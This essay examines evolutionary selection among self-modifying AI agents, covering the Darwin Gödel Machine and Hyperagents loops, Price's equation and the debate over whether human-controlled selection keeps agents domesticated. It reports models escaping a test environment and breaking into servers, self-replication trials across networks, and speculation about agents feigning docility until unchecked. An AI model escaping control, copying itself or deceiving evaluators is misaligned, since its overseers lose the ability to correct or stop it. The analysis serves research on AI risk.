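# Benchmark-Scored Fitness and Survival Fitness in Self-Modifying AI Agents

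## Fitness scored by a test and fitness measured by survival

An AI agent consists of a language model and its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act on a computer. Some agents can edit their own scaffold to produce altered versions of themselves. If this cycle repeats and some versions leave more descendants than others, the population of agents evolves. Biologists call success in leaving descendants fitness. In self-modifying agents, it can depend on a test score or on survival.

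For example, a coding agent might fix 30 of 60 software bugs in a test. A program that humans wrote would compare this result with other agents' results and pick the agent to produce the next versions. A coding agent that nobody tested could also have descendants, because it kept running, found computing power to run on, and made copies that kept running too. The untested agent may be an excellent programmer or a poor one.

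The agent with the 30 fixes has benchmark-scored fitness, meaning that its reproductive success depends on its score on tasks that somebody chose. The untested agent has survival fitness, which is only its success at persisting, obtaining resources and leaving working copies. Some working systems already use benchmark-scored fitness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name in which coding agents rewrite their own code and a test scores each new version. The best agent solved half of the test problems, compared with a fifth for the initial agent. Survival fitness shaped nearly all of living nature but remains hypothetical among AI agents.

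### Lewontin's three conditions

Both cases count as natural selection under the biologist Richard Lewontin's three-condition summary of Darwin's theory. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) states the conditions roughly as follows: individuals differ in form and behaviour, different forms survive and reproduce at different rates, and a parent's contribution to future generations correlates with its offspring's. In 1985 Lewontin reworded them as variation, heredity and differential fitness, with heredity requiring only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes this wording in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of a philosophy of biology textbook.

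Lewontin deliberately leaves the mechanism of inheritance unspecified, so genes are optional. He doesn't require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. The same would hold for agents. Suppose two kinds of agent start in equal numbers, and one doubles every two days while the other doubles every three. After 30 days they have doubled 15 and 10 times, so the faster kind outnumbers the slower by 32 to 1 and makes up 97% of the population, even though neither took anything from the other.

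The agent that fixed 30 bugs meets all three conditions. Variation comes from self-editing, since a parent adds a new tool or changes its workflow and the child differs from it accordingly. The child starts from the parent's code, which supplies heredity. Reproduction differs because the selection rule favours high scorers. (Godfrey-Smith notes that variation need not be random, so it does no harm that a language model writes these changes with a purpose in mind.)

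The untested agent easily meets the conditions of heredity and differences in reproduction, since its copies carry the same files and some lose the machine they run on while others keep it. Variation is the condition that could fail, because computers copy files almost perfectly. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because the viruses reproduce at different rates but nothing introduces mutations. An agent that copied itself exactly would also spread without evolving. Selection could act only if its copies edited their code, kept different notes or switched to different models.

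Even with all three conditions in place, a population may go nowhere. Lewontin called them sufficient, and Godfrey-Smith shows that they are not quite, using an equation that the theorist George Price published in 1970:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(z, w) + \mathrm{E}_w(\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is any measurable trait, $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and $w$ is an individual's number of descendants divided by the population average. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to child, weighted by the parent's number of descendants.

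Suppose two agents can each fix 30 bugs and two others can each fix 20, an average of 25. The strong agents have two children each and the weak ones none, so selection by itself would raise the average by 5. But if self-editing leaves each child able to fix 5 fewer bugs than its parent, the two effects cancel and the average stays at 25. Whether agents improve therefore depends on both which agents reproduce and how good their changes are, whether a benchmark or survival determines who reproduces.

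### A score that causes reproduction, and a count that records it

The two kinds of fitness differ in the order of events. In a benchmark-scored loop, an agent takes a test, and its score determines, under some rule, whether it has children. The score exists before the children do and helps cause them. This is called explicit fitness. It comes from an evaluator, which is anything that scores a variant before deciding whether it may reproduce. An evaluator can be a test program, a human judge or another AI model.

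With implicit fitness, agents have no score. They run or stop, and copy themselves or fail to. An observer can count their descendants afterwards, but the count has no causal effect. Godfrey-Smith's chapter uses the common term for this count, realized fitness, meaning actual reproductive output. In Price's equation, $w$ is this count, and the equation contains no score.

Survival fitness needs no evaluator, because a variant that cannot keep running leaves no copies. Lewontin describes a simple case, an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues. They put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of an enzyme that copies RNA and the building blocks for new strands. They chose the ingredients but did not score the molecules. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and under some conditions mutants copied faster than the original and took over the mixture.

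An evaluator, by contrast, can be wrong, because designers use its score as a stand-in for something else they want, and the two may not match well. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher benchmark score means better coding, and that better coding means a better ability to rewrite one's own code. They warn that a benchmark may leave out properties such as safety and robustness, in which case the loop could amplify bad behaviour over the generations, and they regard benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of general progress. In Price's equation, let $z$ be the quality the designers want. If the score follows some other trait, the covariance between $z$ and fitness $w$ can be zero or negative, and the population's benchmark scores can rise while $z$ stays the same or declines.

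Survival fitness cannot go wrong in this way, since a count of descendants does not stand in for anything else. But the count may be a bad guide to how many descendants an agent of that kind would usually leave. An agent might leave a thousand copies because it was good at persisting, or because the owner of one computer was on holiday and did not stop it. Many biologists and philosophers use "fitness" for the underlying tendency, or propensity, to leave descendants. In Godfrey-Smith's example, an organism with an even chance of having no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, though it will never have exactly five.

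Scores also depend partly on luck. An agent that fixes each bug with a probability of 40% will average 24 out of 60, but will still reach 30 or more in roughly 7% of runs. A human-built loop can retest agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it moves its most promising agents from 60 problems to 200 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software. Selection by survival has no retest, but further generations tend to separate real advantages from lucky ones.

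Survival fitness always depends on the environment. One of Spiegelman's mutant RNAs resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, but without it both doubled every minute. A benchmark score also depends on the environment, but people chose that environment and can inspect it.

### The parts of an evolutionary loop

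Eight parts make up the sort of loop that researchers build.

- The model is the trained neural network from which the agent's decisions come. A frozen model has weights that stay fixed while the scaffold evolves.
- Resources are the processors, memory, storage and network access that the agent runs on, plus whatever pays for them.
- Copying produces a new agent from an old one.
- Variation makes the new agent differ from the old one, for instance through an edit to its code.
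- A check that the copy works weeds out versions that crash or can no longer edit code.
- Scoring assigns each variant a result on chosen tasks.
- Parent selection is the rule that decides which variants produce the next ones.
- The archive stores earlier variants, so that the loop can return to one and branch from it.

Lewontin's conditions require far less than this. A population under survival fitness still needs a model, resources, copying and variation, but it has no separate check, scoring or parent selection, because all three happen when a copy either keeps running and makes further copies or does not. This process doesn't store earlier versions, so a variant that dies out is lost unless a surviving agent happened to keep its files.

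### What a rogue lineage is, and whether one exists

A lineage is an agent and all its descendants, whether made by copying or self-modification. A rogue lineage runs and copies itself outside any human's control, whatever its motives. An agent that spread because of a badly worded instruction would qualify if nobody could stop it. Scheming against developers would not make an agent rogue in this sense if it remained confined to a secure test environment. A rogue lineage does not need to evolve, since it could spread widely as identical copies.

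As of early December 2026, nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of AI agents that evolves outside human control, although many of the year's headlines sound as if someone had. Any account of how such a population would evolve is therefore conditional. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four things that people confuse: breaking into a system, breaking out of one, full escape, and infiltration by an AI insider. Agents have already broken into and out of systems, but full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October.

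The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI's models left a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), sceptics objected that such agents were working toward goals that humans had set. The computer scientist Vishal Misra blamed lax security in the test environments. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, re-examined the year's headlines on November 30 and found four kinds of story, none of which involves a population that survives by copying itself: models that exploited a weakness in their containment, an evaluation that its operators had misconfigured, a flaw in how a coding tool and its host computer trust each other, and a controlled study with decoys.

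The closest approach to fitness measured by survival comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested how close models are to autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model deploys and propagates itself without human control. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (small by current standards) could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and think that a replicator built on them would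 double its numbers every few days at best.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" because the researchers used their own software to launch the agents and instruct them to spread, and the target machines required no password. The objection is fair. The agents were under human control throughout, and they have not shown that they could support themselves on machines whose owners resist. But the trials do suggest that copying is the part of the loop closest to being solved.

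When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. The notes passed something useful from parent to child while the model stayed the same, which is a kind of inheritance. But better notes could produce the whole gain without any variant outcompeting another.

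There are three competing views of where selection among AI agents would lead. According to the domestication view, humans set the criteria and control which agents reproduce, so agents will evolve towards what their breeders want, much as livestock did, and the serious danger starts only if agents escape that control. According to the ecosystem view, selection can pass from the breeders to an open environment that nobody directs, where it will favour whatever persists and spreads, whether or not anyone wants it. According to the self-design view, capable agents in a rogue lineage would write their own tests, score their own variants and deliberately choose their successors, so blind survival would only partly determine which variants continue.

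## How a benchmark-scored loop works and who supplies its parts

All three views start from loops that people built and run, but they disagree about what happens once people stop running them. The loops would then lose whatever people now do for them. Researchers have described several such systems in enough detail to show how much people do in each part of the loop, and the agents do a little more of the work in each later system.

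### Two forerunners

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved only text, and the procedure around the texts stayed as the researchers had written it. Each of the 50 members of the population held two instructions that precede a question to a language model, and a mutation-prompt, which told the model how to rewrite those instructions. The program paired members at random, compared their scores on 100 questions from a benchmark's training set, and overwrote the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Some alterations also changed the mutation-prompts, so the way instructions were rewritten evolved too. After 20 to 30 generations, the best instruction for a set of school maths problems was little more than the word "SOLUTION", with which Google's PaLM 2-L model got 83.9% right. A rival method's best instruction, which told the model to take a deep breath, got 80.2%.

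Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, let the whole scaffold vary. Their system, which other researchers call ADAS, relied on a meta agent, an agent that writes or alters other agents. The meta agent ran on GPT-4 and programmed each new agent in Python after looking through an archive of earlier agents and their scores. The new agent then answered validation questions from a benchmark, using the cheaper GPT-3.5, and was added to the archive with its score. After 30 rounds, the best agent scored 53.4% on a multilingual maths test, while the best hand-designed agent tested scored 39.0%. But the agents in the archive only answered questions, and the meta agent never changed. Hu and colleagues left improving it to future work.

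### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agent that solves the tasks also writes the next version of itself. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so they tested each rewrite instead.

They began with a single agent built on a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. They kept it simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. Their program then ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

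An iteration starts when the program picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent. For agent $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be the share of test tasks that it solved and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability $p_i$ that the program picks it is

$$p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_0)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

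The factor $s_i$ rises with the score, and $h_i$ falls with each working child. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and left out any agent with a perfect score.

If one agent solves half the tasks, the starting agent solves a fifth, and neither has children, their products $s_i h_i$ are 0.5 and about 0.047, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to become the parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its product drops to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The product never reaches zero, so any agent in the archive without a perfect score can still become a parent.

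People designed the penalty for having children, which stops the loop from spending all its time on the current best variant. Survival fitness has no such rule, although crowding could have a similar effect if copies of a successful variant competed for the same machines.

Next the parent adds a feature to its own code. Zhang and colleagues had a different model, OpenAI's o1, propose the feature because they found it better at reasoning. They gave o1 the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted fix and the benchmark's hidden tests, and asked for one improvement that would be useful on any software project. o1 wrote this up as a feature request, and the parent carried it out. The researchers see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing its own failures. Because o1 had the hidden tests, the answers could in principle have ended up in an agent's code, but the researchers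 read through logs and modifications and found no sign of that.

Most of the changes were ordinary ones that a human programmer would make. Later agents could view a range of lines and replace a single passage, whereas the starting agent had to handle whole files. One change added a check that rejected any fix that was empty or edited only test files, and let the agent try again, up to three attempts in all. Other changes made the agent produce several solutions and had a model choose the best.

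The program keeps the child only if it compiles and can still edit code. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of children met this standard, so almost half of the self-edits produced a broken agent. A failure does little harm in this setting because the parent stays in the archive and the program can pick it again.

Testing is expensive, so it proceeds in stages. On SWE-bench, each child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the archive's top two then attempts another 140, for 200 in total. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, agents first attempt 10 tasks, and those that solve over 40% attempt 50 more.

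People chose all of these tasks, and the first 60 from SWE-bench come from only two Python projects. Of these, 35 are from Django, a framework for building websites, and 25 are from Sphinx, which generates documentation. The last 50 of the 60 belong to a shortened benchmark that its maker intended to be representative of the whole. Still, for most agents in the run, the number of children depended on their ability to repair these two projects.

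Finally, every working child goes into the archive with its score. That includes children that did worse than their parents.

### What the loop achieved and what it cost

Within 80 iterations, the best SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among open-source agents whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced by April 2025, the best was designed by human engineers and solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. So the loop roughly matched the best of these open-source agents, though closed commercial agents were still ahead.

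On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that the loop used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the selection tasks weren't easier. The best agent therefore probably scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark because of luck or a good fit to the selection tasks. Still, more than half of the gain also appeared on the full benchmark, and the best agents beat the starting agent with some other models and on other benchmarks.

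Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants outperformed every earlier agent. A loop that kept only the current best agent would have dropped both.

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, which are repeats of an experiment with one part removed or replaced:

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
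|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any change | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version that follows the ADAS design, the starting agent writes every change, working from test logs and an archive. This version still nearly doubled the SWE-bench score, so much of the DGM's gain did not need self-improvement. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 points.

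Removing the archive did far more damage. Without it, the system keeps one agent at a time, and any child that can still edit code replaces its parent, whatever its score. The agents barely improved, even though they still received a diagnosis of their failures at every step. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to selection by viability alone, and its result is discouraging for the idea that viability builds skill. But it is weak evidence about a real population, because a single line of descent has no rivals, whereas in a large population better variants might crowd out worse ones.

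Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the table's gaps of eight to ten points on that benchmark are well beyond the usual spread. A bigger worry is that each version got the same number of iterations but not the same budget. A run of the full DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Better agents often use more computation per task, so part of the full DGM's lead may come from spending more. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that a costly method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheap one that stalls, but that doesn't show what the cheaper versions would have done with another $12,000.

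The evaluator, which survival fitness does without, probably accounted for most of the cost of this run. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one 60-task SWE-bench evaluation at $350. If 51.3% of the 80 children reached this stage, these evaluations came to about $14,000, not counting the 200-task evaluations or the failed children. On Polyglot, with the cheaper o3-mini model doing the tasks, a 60-task evaluation cost about $5.

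It is unclear whether more money would have bought more progress. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, wrote in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that DGMs improve themselves more the more computing power they get. The paper itself is more cautious and treats longer runs as an open question.

### Hyperagents and the editable improvement procedure

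The agents in the DGM could not change the diagnosis step, in which o1 reads the logs under a prompt that people wrote. That limit is tolerable only in domains like coding, where the tests measure the skill that self-editing needs, and judging research papers takes a different skill. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed step in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up to the DGM by some of the same researchers. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself.

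The first meta agent had almost no guidance beyond a prompt telling it to modify any part of the code in a given folder. It could read earlier agents and their results and see how many iterations remained. It could change anything inside the program, including prompts, tools, memory, error handling, the order of steps and the number of calls to the model.

The model, the evaluator, the tasks, the total number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the parent selection rule lay outside the program, where no agent could alter them. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation and to make runs comparable. The selection rule was nearly the same as the DGM's, but its midpoint $\alpha_0$ was the average score of the three best agents so far instead of 0.5, so the midpoint rose as the population improved.

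The agents used the new freedom largely for bookkeeping. Without being told to, they wrote code that logged each version's scores and created a memory file for later versions to consult. In one entry, the agent noted that version 66 had accepted 94% of the research papers it judged, blamed an over-correction in the version before, and set out stricter criteria for the next attempt. Notes also helped later copies in Anthropic's replication trials, but here the facts in them came from an evaluator, which detected that version 66 was worse by comparing its judgments with correct answers that someone had collected.

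On coding, the editable procedure brought no advantage. Over five runs on Polyglot the median score on the selection tasks rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, against 38.0% for the original DGM, and on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. The benefit appeared on other kinds of task. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper, and another was to design reward functions, the scoring formulas by which a simulated robot learns to move. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 iterations with both tasks together and then scored the best agents on held-out tests:

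| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis prompt that people rewrote for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from learning the format. The task is a choice between accept and reject, and an agent that accepted nearly everything got 49%, so 71% is better compared with the 50% expected from guessing than with zero. The lead over the rewritten DGM is not statistically significant. Hyperagents did show that agents could adapt the improvement procedure to a new kind of task, which people had previously done by hand. Some of the adapted procedures also helped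 on a task the agents had not seen.

Zhang and colleagues also report that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which fits poorly with the idea that such systems keep improving as long as they have computing power. They suspect the cause is the fixed set of tasks and evaluation signal. If so, a human-built scorer both drives and limits the improvement, because once the agents have learned what they can from the tests, there is little left to select for in later generations.

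### When agents choose the parents

In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues let the newest agent rewrite the rule for selecting parents as well as the rest of its code. The rule initially picked parents at random. They compared this loop with one that always picked parents at random and one that used their own handcrafted rule, running each version five times. They measured performance by averaging the test scores on paper review and robot rewards. The initial agent's average was 0.030.

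| Who or what picks the parents | Median score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| A rule that agents can rewrite | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| The researchers' formula | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

In every run the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard method from the theory of gambling machines, the upper confidence bound. It gives each candidate parent its score plus a bonus for being little tried:

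$$\text{value}_i = \text{score}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of children so far in the whole population, $n_i$ is the number that agent $i$ has had, and $c$ sets how much exploration counts. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and some explored more widely when scores stopped rising. These versions did not beat the researchers' simple formula, and Zhang and colleagues think their complexity made them fragile.

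The differences between the three versions are not statistically significant, so the ranking may not hold up. When the loop chose parents at random, the score still rose from 0.030 to 0.428. The formatting problem again accounts for part of that gain, and the researchers still used scores to pick the best agent at the end. But much of the improvement must have come from the edits themselves. A meta agent that reads the results of earlier versions before deciding what to fix can make improvements without waiting for selection to separate good changes from bad. In the terms of Price's equation, the gain came through the average change from parent to child rather than through the covariance between skill and number of children.

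This gives the self-design view limited support, because the agents wrote their selection rules and chose their edits using scores from an evaluator they had not built and could not change. Runs with randomly chosen parents and informative test results did fairly well, but the experiments did not include random parent selection without the test results.

### Who supplies each part

Zhang and colleagues note that every working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment and objective, and they would like to push that boundary outward in future work. The table shows where it lies now for the eight parts of a loop. Copying looks trivial in both systems because the researchers provide the containers and the program that does the copying, and nobody tries to stop it. Variation is the only part that the agents now clearly supply themselves.

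| Part of the loop | Who supplies it in the DGM | Who supplies it in Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic and OpenAI, with frozen weights | Anthropic and OpenAI, with frozen weights |
| Resources | The researchers: isolated containers with time limits, and about $22,000 for a SWE-bench run | The researchers: isolated containers with time limits, and about 84 million tokens of model use for 100 iterations on paper review and robot rewards |
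| Copying | The researchers' program, which keeps the parent and runs the edited code as a new agent | The researchers' program, in the same way |
| Variation | Shared: o1 proposes a change under a prompt that the researchers wrote, and the parent writes the code | The agent, which proposes and writes the change and can rewrite its own way of doing so; the researchers wrote the first version |
| Check that the copy works | The researchers' program: the child must compile and still be able to edit code | The researchers' program: the child must compile |
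| Scoring | A human-built test harness with tasks that people chose from SWE-bench or Polyglot | Human-built evaluators with tasks that people chose, including real conference decisions for paper review |
| Parent selection | The researchers' formula | The researchers' formula in the main experiments; the newest agent in the preliminary test |
| Archive | The researchers' program | The researchers' program; agents can read it and keep notes of their own |

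## The view that human selection keeps AI agents domesticated

Researchers wrote the formula that determines which agents have offspring in the Darwin Gödel Machine, much as a dog breeder chooses which dogs have puppies. According to Boudry and Friederich, this kind of control is the most important fact about how AI systems now evolve. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argued that we should expect selfish AI because AI systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions and natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich think that "natural selection" changes meaning partway through this argument. In their view, Lewontin's conditions cover selection by a breeder as well as selection that nobody directs, but only the undirected kind tends to produce selfishness.

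### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually judge whether animals are domesticated by whether humans control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own are feral. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI and find that developers decide which systems to build, release and discard. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models.

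Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reads the Darwin Gödel Machine the same way. Its agents rewrite themselves, but success on SWE-bench or Polyglot largely determines which of them become parents, and no agent reproduces on its own. The hyperagents that rewrote the rule for choosing parents come a little closer to the cats, but the researchers' program still made the copies, and the run ended after a number of iterations the researchers had set.

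Domesticated AI systems can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and a military could select AI systems for lethality. Those systems would still count as domesticated as long as people decided which designs to reproduce, so safety depends on what the breeders want and how well they can measure it.

Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, though, the researchers controlled the reproduction of self-modifying agents but selected them for solving coding tasks rather than for docility. The score penalised disobedience only if it led to fewer solved tasks. The agents' obedience came mostly from Anthropic's training of the frozen model before the loop began.

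### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions give a yes or no answer, but Boudry and Friederich want one that comes in degrees. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which places each evolving population in an abstract "Darwinian space". The axes are properties that vary by degree, such as how accurately the population's members copy themselves, or how much their success depends on their own features rather than on chance. Populations in one region are full, or paradigmatic, cases of Darwinian evolution, and populations further from that region are more marginal. The cells of a growing body are marginal because, although they multiply and vary, fitness differences do not determine which survive. Empires are also marginal because they expand and shrink but have no clearly defined offspring.

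The table compares a full case with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with a hypothetical population of agents that spread unsupervised.

| Property | Full Darwinian case | Darwin Gödel Machine | Unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with rare errors | Exact, followed by a deliberate edit | Exact, unless agents edit themselves |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a whole new feature | From an altered note to a different model |
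| Effect of a typical change | Usually slight | Almost half of the edits break the agent | Unknown |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From one parent's code | From a parent, perhaps with code from elsewhere |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation | A model's diagnosis of a failed task | Probably a model's guess at what would help |
| What decides reproduction | The individual's own survival and breeding | Mainly a score on tasks that people chose | Whether copies keep running and copying |

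Benchmark-scored agents are a marginal case in nearly every row. Hyperagents and the agents in ADAS are even more marginal on inheritance because they could draw on earlier agents that were not their parents. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lines of descent become tangled in this way.

They give most weight to direction by intelligent agents, which can shape both variation and selection. They think selection matters more, because a breeder who starts from random mutations still ends up with the animals the breeder prefers. An escape would therefore change the last row, which matters most to them. The variation could stay as directed as before, because a language model would still write the edits, so even a feral population of agents would be an unusual kind of Darwinian population.

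### Why ability need not bring a survival drive

Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if one of its unconditional goals is to keep existing, and perhaps to reproduce, whatever its designers want. Undirected selection tends to produce selfish creatures because staying alive and gathering resources lead to more descendants in almost any environment. When humans do the breeding, selfish traits can be fatal, since people put down dogs that attack them. On this account, selfishness comes from a particular history of selection, not from intelligence alone.

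Boudry gives the example of chess programs, which people have selected for strength for decades. The best now far outplay any grandmaster and have not become harder to control. Boudry concludes that a drive for self-preservation must be programmed in or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection".

The chess example counts against the claim that skill of any kind brings a wish to survive, but it is weak evidence about agents that act on computers. A chess program only produces moves, so it would have no means of escaping control even if it had a reason to. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, and it gets better at both in a benchmark-scored loop.

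The engineer Eric Drexler (2025) makes a related argument about training in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so the need to survive shapes every feature animals have. In machine learning, developers select parameters, architectures, training procedures and data by how well the resulting system performs, and no step rewards a system for persisting. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals.

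The argument fits agent-level loops less well, because selection in these loops acts on whole agents. But it still doesn't reward persistence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, even a low-scoring agent stays in the archive, and agents differ only in how often the program picks them as parents.

Boudry gives different figures for how long undirected selection would need to produce a survival drive. He refers to thousands of generations in the essay with the chess example and to millions of rounds in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?* Neither figure comes from an experiment with agents. Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator built on small models to double its numbers every few days at best. At three days per generation, a thousand generations would take about eight years, and a million would take more than 8,000.

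Both figures also depend on the assumption that the population starts with no such tendency, which may be false of language models. Drexler points out that these models learn from text by and about people who value their own survival and pursue power, and can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them to. Drexler adds that such patterns are easier to change than a drive that evolution built in. Boudry agrees that models imitate, but says this produces only the appearance of deception or ambition, as when a chatbot professes its love.

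That distinction matters much less for survival fitness than for what a model wants, if it wants anything. An agent that copied itself because it was continuing a story about a runaway AI would leave as many copies as one with a real drive to survive. If its copies kept the parts of its notes or prompts that led to the story, selection could spread the behaviour without first having to create it. So the long evolution of selfishness that Boudry describes might be much shorter for agents built on language models.

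### Breeding for the ability that control depends on

A breeder's control also depends on the breeder being cleverer than the animals. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose fitness criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They object that farmers bred cattle and maize for traits such as milk taste or stalk size, which hardly affect how easily people can control them, while developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted in Boudry).

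Boudry replies, with the chess computer as his example, that greater capacity does not by itself create an incentive to escape. This seems right, but control can also fail without such an incentive, because a capable agent may get past its controls while pursuing an ordinary goal. The OpenAI models that got out of their test environment in July were, as sceptics stressed, working towards goals that people had set.

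Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour (its phenotype, in biological terms) because nobody understands its inner workings well enough, and that rare catastrophic failures can slip through such tests. If an agent did something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 200 tasks, the longest that the Darwin Gödel Machine used on SWE-bench, would reveal it only about 2% of the time.

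Boudry accepts that evaluation will probably be of this kind, but says that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing about genetics. This shows that people can breed successfully without understanding the mechanism, but not that they avoid nasty surprises. Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A poisonous potato harms only the people who eat it, whereas an agent with a rare fault might make copies that share it.

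An agent that understood the selection criteria could also fool its developers by acting docile until nobody was checking. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain, because an agent has a reason to hide its motives only if it already has motives to hide. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They do not claim to have ruled out deception that arises in other ways, for instance in training.

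### Many breeders instead of one

The domestication view also seems to assume that somebody controls selection. Anyone can copy and modify shared agent templates and open-weight models, whose trained parameters are available to download. According to Müller and colleagues, users, hobbyists and competitors then all shape which versions spread, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for engagement and attackers select for offensive ability.

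Boudry replies that having many selectors does not make selection blind. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless uncoordinated human decisions. Dogs became so varied because breeders wanted different things, and Boudry argues that the same variety in what people want makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed agents for criminal purposes, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

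This answers the charge that selection among open models is already blind, but it doesn't settle who controls reproduction, which is Boudry and Friederich's own test. The developer of an open model cannot recall the copies. Each user controls only their own, and a single careless or malicious user can release a copy from control. Variety among breeders makes a single type less likely to take over, but it also increases the number of people who could release a copy this way.

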